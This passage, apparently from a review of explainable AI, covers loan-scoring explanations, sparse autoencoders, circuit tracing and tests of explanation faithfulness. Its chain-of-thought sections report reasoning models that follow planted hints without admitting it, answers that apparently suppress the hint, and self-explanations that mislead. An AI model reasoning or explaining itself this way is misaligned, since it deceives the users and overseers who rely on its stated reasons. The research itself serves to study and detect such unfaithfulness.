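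| Reference | Applicant's | 54 | 51.4 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 30 | 30.9 |

The comparison shows where LIME can be trusted, but it also reveals a serious error. The pass mark is 50, so LIME implies that the bank would still refuse the applicant if their debts fell to the typical level, when in fact the bank would lend. This supports another of Afroogh and colleagues' points, that explanations tend to be least accurate near the boundary between decisions, where people most need them. With 200 inputs, nobody could check every combination, so the engineer could estimate the average error but not be sure of the error for a particular applicant. *Data over dialogue* (2025) raises this milder worry without the paradox, arguing that a post-hoc explanation adds another layer of uncertainty because users may not know how faithful it is.

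The definition of $P$ also covers both false explanations and true but incomplete ones. For example, $P$ includes the counterfactual "with typical debts, your score would have been 50", which is true and which the applicant can act on. The philosopher Sullivan argues that understanding a phenomenon through a model depends on the high-level features the model relies on and on outside evidence linking them to the phenomenon, not on the model's inner details. An accuracy figure is a far simpler description of a model than any heatmap, yet the sceptics do not think it useless. They could answer that an accuracy figure isn't meant to explain how the model works.

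An explanation simpler than the model can be useful, but people can easily read too much into it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* compares a local explanation to a snapshot of one flat spot on a mountain. The picture is accurate, but someone who had seen nothing else would think the land was flat.

### Verification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations for end users with what they call Interactive AI. Specialists in each field would help design a system, test its predictions against established knowledge and actual outcomes, and certify it for use. Panels of experts would set the criteria, and audits would track accuracy in different settings. Ordinary users would then rely on the system much as patients rely on a prescription because they trust the doctor who wrote it, without needing to understand the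 chemistry.

They consider this especially important for AI agents that call on other agents and choose their own tools. Explaining one model's output does little to explain a failure that arises when several models interact. They recommend tamper-resistant records of what each agent did and software that enforces rules while the agents are working.

Afroogh and colleagues object to having the experts check the explanations as well, because an expert's approval would give an unfaithful explanation authority without making it true. This objection holds if the expert only judges whether the explanation sounds sensible. But an expert who changes an input and reruns the model is testing the explanation, and can reject it.

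They admit that certification has its own dangers. Experts have biases and disagree over values, reviews could delay useful systems, and powerful interests could capture the panels. People without access to a certified expert might lose out. The programme keeps more of explainable AI than its rhetoric implies. It includes Miller's evaluative AI, as well as LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, which it keeps for developers under the name "model-centered interpretability".

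### What tests miss

Testers can only check for problems under conditions they have thought of. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease, it learned to recognise which system an X-ray came from. According to *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, this improved its predictions on the pooled X-rays but not on those from a new hospital. A sceptic can fairly say that a test revealed the weakness, but that test required X-rays from outside the original hospitals. The makers of the horse pictures went years without a comparable test because nobody suspected the copyright tags.

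The comparison with medicines is weakest here because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital and acts on broadly similar bodies, while a model's success may depend on the scanners and habits of the place that supplied its data. A bank also cannot tell from its records how many of its refusals were mistakes, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

Explanations can suggest what to test. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* points out that a cancer model may have learned an accidental pattern if its heatmap highlights folds in the tissue or marks left by the scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists the highlighting of surgical staples and pen marks as a weakness of heatmaps. But as with the copyright tags, the heatmap may be correct and the network at fault.

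When an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to know whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a system that read doctors' requests for brain scans and chose the type of scan. Integrated gradients highlighted words whose removal sharply reduced the system's accuracy, yet experts found that the highlights often missed the medically decisive terms. The model might have been using the wrong words, the explanation might have been incomplete, or the removal test might have been too crude. Only someone able to rerun the model on altered text could find out which.

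Developers can both explain and test their systems, as most sceptics accept. Rozario and Čevora call diagnosis during development the most reliable use of explanations. Some clinical researchers who favour explanations also want both. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends explanations that doctors can compare with known signs of cancer, but never as a substitute for a clinical trial. The third premise is stronger for end users, since they cannot check what they see, and the apartment experiments showed that even a readable model can increase over-reliance. Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations can help doctors justify decisions they base on an AI's advice. They also argue that explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together, a claim that trials can settle.

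### Reasons owed to the person refused

A trial cannot settle whether a rejected loan applicant is owed a reason. According to the first premise, explanations are a means to other ends, and Afroogh and colleagues conclude that a system that was always right would need none. Patients who take aspirin want the same thing as their doctors, so evidence that it works may be enough for them, but an applicant and a bank have opposing interests in the decision. Even if the model correctly predicts that the applicant will default, the applicant may object that it based the prediction on a period of illness, and that a bank should not hold illness against anyone. To make that objection, the applicant has to know what information the model used.

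Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that giving people reasons for a decision has value beyond helping them win an appeal. It acknowledges that they can think for themselves, and it lets them criticise the decision publicly even when no court will hear them. Applicants who are told only that a system is 95% accurate on average get neither benefit, and they cannot tell whether they are among the other 5%.

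The sceptics can answer that the bank could let applicants correct their records and ask a person to reconsider the decision, without explaining the model. That would catch a mistyped income, but it would not reveal an objectionable criterion unless the bank also published the model's inputs.

Post-hoc explanations may also fail to give applicants the reason they are owed. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a *motivating* reason, which moved someone to act, from a *normative* reason, which would justify the act. They argue that an effective explanation should give the motivating reason, and that post-hoc methods give a normative one at most. If the bank cites an applicant's debts when the model responded to the postcode, the bank has justified the refusal without telling the applicant why it happened.

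## Explaining language models: their internals and their own accounts

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a *large language model*, a neural network that writes text, and has it read each application and draft the reply. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the application and the reply so far. A feature attribution divides a single number, such as the score of 30, among the inputs, but a reply of 200 tokens has 200 separate probabilities. For an application of 1,000 tokens, an attribution method would produce 200,000 numbers, none of which would show why the letter as a whole refuses the loan.

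Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem, because almost any change to the application alters some of the wording, and someone has to decide which alterations matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different outputs for the same input. Methods like LIME would have to run a model with billions of weights on thousands of altered applications.

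Researchers have mostly tried to get around these problems in one of two ways. Some use *mechanistic interpretability*, which means reverse-engineering the computation inside the network, because they think anything less may produce only a plausible story. Others ask the model for its reasons, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

### Superposition

A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs a number called its *activation*. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret even though they are the obvious place to start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active reveals very little about what the network is processing.

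One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A *feature* here means a property of the text, such as being in Arabic script. If a layer has four neurons and each feature activates two of them, there are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. Arabic script might activate neurons 1 and 2, for example, and DNA sequences might activate neurons 1 and 3. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so anyone who studied only neuron 1 would see it respond to three unrelated features.

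The scheme fails when several features occur together. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates 3 and 4, all four are active. The same four would be active for two other features with the pairs 1–3 and 2–4, so the activations don't show which features are present. A network can still work despite this ambiguity if each feature is rare, as most subjects are in a large body of text.

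### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. Bricken and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, used it as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations $x$ of one layer. They used 8 billion of these records.
2. Pass each record through an *encoder*, which computes how active every candidate feature is:

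$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr)_i$$

3. Rebuild the record from the active features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron:

$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

4. Adjust all the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

5. Look at the texts on which each feature is active, and give it a name.

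ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The autoencoder learns the weights $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$. In step 4, the first term is the *reconstruction loss*, which grows as the rebuilt record differs more from the real one. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which grows with the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

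The four-neuron layer shows why the penalty helps. When Arabic script appears, neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 and the others 0. The autoencoder could rebuild this with two features, one for each neuron, for a total activity of 2. It could also use a single feature that points equally at both neurons, which needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because directions have length one. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has the lower penalty.

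Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with only one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on the autoencoder with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it. A second language model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature.

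To check whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented. A rater from outside the team would have made the result more convincing.

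The 4,096 features also left part of the layer unexplained. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with those rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 features it kept 94.5%. But adding features also changes what the features represent. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The version with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. The explanation therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher chooses, just as a LIME explanation depends partly on the chosen neighbourhood. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that larger autoencoders get closer to it.

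### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a *replacement model*, in which features related to those of a sparse autoencoder replace the neurons in every layer. For a given input, they add correction terms so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's. They then draw an *attribution graph*, in which the points are active features and the lines show how much each feature contributes to later ones. A program removes the least important points, usually about nine in ten. Researchers group the remaining features by meaning and test the resulting explanation by suppressing features in the original model.

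*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the computation.

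A medical example is closer to the kind of explanation a doctor might want. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Its internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

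The replacement model is itself a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection applies to it: it can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases. Suppressing features in the original model is a good answer to this objection, because it tests whether the effects predicted by the explanation occur. But Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The method also took as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this gap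 a few months later.

### Practical tests of the internal tools

By then, much of the field's effort was going into this approach. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 31% were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% were about feature attribution and saliency maps. A paper could count towards more than one topic.

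The first practical comparisons were disappointing for sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with *linear probes* for detecting harmful user requests. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, much like the one TCAV uses to find its "striped" direction. The probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar requests. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

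It did find one use for the features, which quickly exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets. A classifier could have relied on these differences, as the horse classifier relied on its tag. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

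These failures could mean that the autoencoders had found the wrong features or that the tasks didn't suit them. Tests on real language models can't settle which, because nobody knows the models' true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead created artificial data from features they chose. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction loss is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

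The broadest recent test is *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). They looked for odd behaviour in language models and then edited the input to find its cause. Google's model Gemma, for example, misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict which edits would change the behaviour. This predictor always saw the original exchange, and sometimes it could also consult one of three tools that read a model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two newer ones that describe activations in ordinary sentences.

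None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually detected the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared in the output of one of the newer tools in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier "auditing games", where researchers train a hidden quirk into a model and others try to find it. Naturally occurring behaviour may be harder to analyse, or the trained quirks may have left unusually clear traces. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, so the study did not test the experiments that circuit tracers use to confirm their graphs.

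### The hint experiment

Asking the model is much easier. A *self-explanation* is a reason the model gives for its answer, and a *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Either can be plausible without being faithful. Lindsey and colleagues saw this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

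Few researchers can trace a circuit for every answer, so most test faithfulness from outside with a planted hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

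The result is the share

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They planted suggested answers, or arranged the example questions so that the right answers followed a pattern. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these cues shifted the models' answers significantly, but the models did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

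In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint led a model to switch its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that rewarding the models for correct answers raised these rates at first, but they soon levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from several studies that reasoning models still do better than other language models.

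Young repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The worst model did so in 39.7% and the best in 89.9%, and size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| The hint attributes the answer to | Reasoning acknowledges it |
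|---|---|
| The model's own reply in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| An automatic grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young thinks the more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of "acknowledge" may explain the difference. Judging the same responses differently also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

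Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that the models suppress the information. Brevity may also be part of the reason, since the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Someone who reads only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

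Newer tests try to rule out other reasons for a model's switch to the hinted answer. *CRoS* (October 2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines whether the written steps still matter once a cue is present. A small reasoning model agreed with the cued answer 37% of the time before it saw the cue and 95% afterwards. In most of the cued responses, no single step made much difference to the outcome.

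### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting something is different from misreporting it. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it must omit most of it. It may leave out the hint and still describe reasoning that led to the answer.

They tested this by separating two ways in which a hint can act. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer when it reads question $x$ followed by reasoning $c$. Write $x_h$ for the question with the hint, and $c_h$ for the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

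$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by substituting the new reasoning without the hint. If the reasoning did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. In three small models given the professor hint, it was clearly above zero even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

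Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. One model had an almost 90% chance of acknowledging the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the chance of acknowledgement when the hint was an answer key in the question's data. The models thus seem to omit some hints by chance and others almost every time. The automatic judge was poor at recognising acknowledgements, but two of the study's other tests gave the same overall results when limited to responses containing none of the hint's words.

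This is good evidence against dismissing chains of thought altogether, but it does little to help the loan applicant. Suppose a manager has written "probably a refusal" in the file, and the bank's model then produces three paragraphs about the applicant's debts. Those paragraphs may well have made the model more likely to refuse. But the applicant would still not find out about the manager's note, and would not see the 15 other versions of the letter that might mention it.

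### Predicting behaviour from stated reasons

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from a test that plants no hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or someone earns over $50,000. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different person, with and without its explanation. With $A$ for the share of correct predictions, the measure is

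$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the gain is that share, 30%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%, and using the chain of thought instead of the explanation led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

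Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across the income questions, though, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe complicated criteria, and are not covering up social bias. These results all concern yes-or-no answers about people described in a few facts, not longer texts such as letters or legal summaries.

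### Which account the bank and the applicant can use

A traced circuit that has held up in experiments is the more faithful kind of account, because it describes steps shown to affect the output, but few people could use one. The bank would need a specialist to name and group the features, and access to the network's activations, which it lacks if it rents the model from another company. Even after a program removes the unimportant parts, a graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines. An engineer who suspects a particular fault might find the graph worth studying, but the applicant asking about a refusal would not.

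A self-explanation suits the applicant much better because it is in plain language, can respond to the contrast the applicant has in mind, and allows follow-up questions, which Miller considers essential to explanation. But its wording doesn't show whether it is one of the misleading 5–15%.

The bank can check a stated reason without examining the network's internals. If the reason in the letter is the applicant's debts, an engineer can lower the debts in the file, run the model several times and see whether it still refuses. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of check with an AI investigator that makes 5 to 15 edits for each odd behaviour, for about one or two dollars. They trust the measured effects of the edits more than the investigator's written summaries, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

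They also used the results to train models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The training carried over to kinds of input not included in training, such as planted hints. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less reliably, although an applicant would receive the explanation in that form.

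## Do explanations report what the model does?

Supporters and critics of post-hoc explanation disagree first about faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches what the model computed. If SHAP attributes a 13-point drop in the applicant's score to debts, the bank's engineer cannot check that number against the model's true reasons. Nobody has a list of those reasons for an opaque model, and SHAP would be unnecessary if they did.

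Many researchers have judged explanations by whether they look reasonable, rather than by testing whether they report what the model does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. A heatmap that highlights the horse in a horse picture looks reasonable, but a method that highlighted any large object would produce the same map.

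Tests of faithfulness have since become more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the 617 papers in their survey claimed to test it. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who use the methods, 23.5% had not tested faithfulness in a recent project or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

### Deleting the important inputs

The simplest test is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model was using those inputs. But deleting parts of a photograph leaves grey holes, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may fail because the image is unlike its training data.

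In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 76.7% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from seeing pictures unlike those it was trained on.

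They therefore proposed a test called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. A good ranking should lower accuracy more.

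Plain gradients, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation* did no better than random removal on three image datasets, and usually did worse. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. None of the three methods beat a simple edge filter, which marks outlines without using the network. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

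ROAR also has a weakness, because the retrained network is not the one being explained. Suppose the bank's records contain both monthly and annual income, and its model uses only the monthly figure. A faithful explanation would rank monthly income highly, but a retrained model could use annual income instead and lose no accuracy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, for example when the removed pixels leave a hole in the shape of a bird.

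The test is also biased towards blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird picture, neither of which used any information about the network. A retrained network was right 71% of the time after they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% of the time after they removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

They then blurred the maps from various methods. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of those two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the removed regions.

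### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely.

The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, a coarser map taken from a late layer of the network. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM alone did change. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network memorised the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero.

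With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but their sizes still showed the outline of a bird. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the network has learned nothing. A viewer who sees only the brightness of the map could mistake it for a real explanation.

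Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how the tester compares two maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some numerical measures showed a change between maps that looked very similar. It counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully.

The result also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained each network to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained networks clearly differed from those for a random network. Some of the original failures may therefore have occurred because the pictures had only one thing to highlight.

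The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because new weights would produce different speckle.

### Artificial scenes with known answers

Researchers can also create pictures in which they know which parts matter. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and about 140,000 questions. For 39,761 of the questions, a single object contains the answer. If the question is what colour the small cube is, the heatmap should highlight that cube.

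They score a map in two ways. Suppose the cube covers 500 pixels. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the map's total relevance that falls on the cube:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cube}}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the relevance the map gives to pixel $p$. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the 500 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the cube.

This test uses the original network and unaltered images. An edge filter would do badly on it because it gives the same map for every question about a scene, while the target changes with the question. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons.

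The weakness is that the researchers can't be sure which parts of the image the network used, even though they know where the answer is. If the network had learned to recognise cubes by their shadows, a faithful map would highlight the shadow and lose points. Arras and colleagues reduced this risk by using a plain background and often placing objects close together or partly behind one another. A method that works on drawn cubes may also fail on other images, such as chest X-rays.

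### Quantus and robustness

Quantus, a software toolkit that Anna Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, lets researchers run many such tests on the same explanation. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of measures:

- **Faithfulness:** whether changing important inputs changes the output.
- **Robustness:** whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly.
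- **Localisation:** whether the map falls on the right object.
- **Complexity:** whether the explanation relies on few inputs.
- **Randomisation:** whether it changes when the model or labels do.
- **Axiomatic:** whether it satisfies mathematical conditions such as completeness.

Researchers continue to extend it. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a measure that compares an explanation with the same ranking turned upside down.

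There are many measures of faithfulness, but it is unclear which one to trust. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reports that these measures rank methods inconsistently, and that developers could choose the one on which their own method does best. Developers can also build models that yield misleading explanations.

Robustness can conflict with faithfulness. An edge filter is very robust because it produces the same map whatever the network has learned, but for the same reason the map gives no information about the network. An unstable explanation, by contrast, may accurately reflect an unstable model.

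*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of heart recordings, shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. It trained networks on the same data, changing only the random starting point. All of the networks performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, and was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. The networks may have used different parts of the signal, in which case the maps could all be faithful. But a doctor could not use any one map to learn which parts of a heartbeat indicate disease.

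### How often methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so a user may need to know which is best. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal for which one explanation counted a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

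The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, because methods use different scales. They cared about which inputs came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. To see how they work, suppose two methods give these top four inputs for the same loan score, where a minus sign means that the input lowered it:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
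|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts (−) | Debts (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Years in job (+) | Years in job (−) |
| 4 | Missed payments (−) | Income (−) |

Three of the four inputs appear in both lists, so *feature agreement* is 0.75. Debts and years in job have the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 0.5. Debts and income have the same sign in both, so *sign agreement* is also 0.5. Only debts match in both position and sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 0.25.

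The other two measures compare how the methods rank the inputs that the user selects. If the user selects debts, income and years in job, the methods agree on the order of two of the three pairs, so the *pairwise rank agreement* is 0.67. The *rank correlation*, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on tabular, text and image data. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts by importance were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan data, which had 20 inputs. On news text, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

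Agreement between explanation methods on images varied with the size of the parts they scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of an image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

The researchers then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that included it. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

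Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested a measure such as faithfulness. With so few people, these proportions are rough. Similarly, in the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

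### What an attribution of +6 implies

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines what anyone can learn from a perfectly computed attribution. As an illustration, two models each take a single input, and half the people in the reference group have a value of 1 while the other half have a value of 9.

| Input | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
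|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Output of model B | 4 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Models A and B both have an average output of 4 for the reference group and an output of 10 for a person whose input is 5, so the attribution is +6 in both. But if that person raises the input to 6, the output rises to 11 in model A and falls to 9 in model B. The attribution correctly measures how far the output is above average, but it doesn't show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

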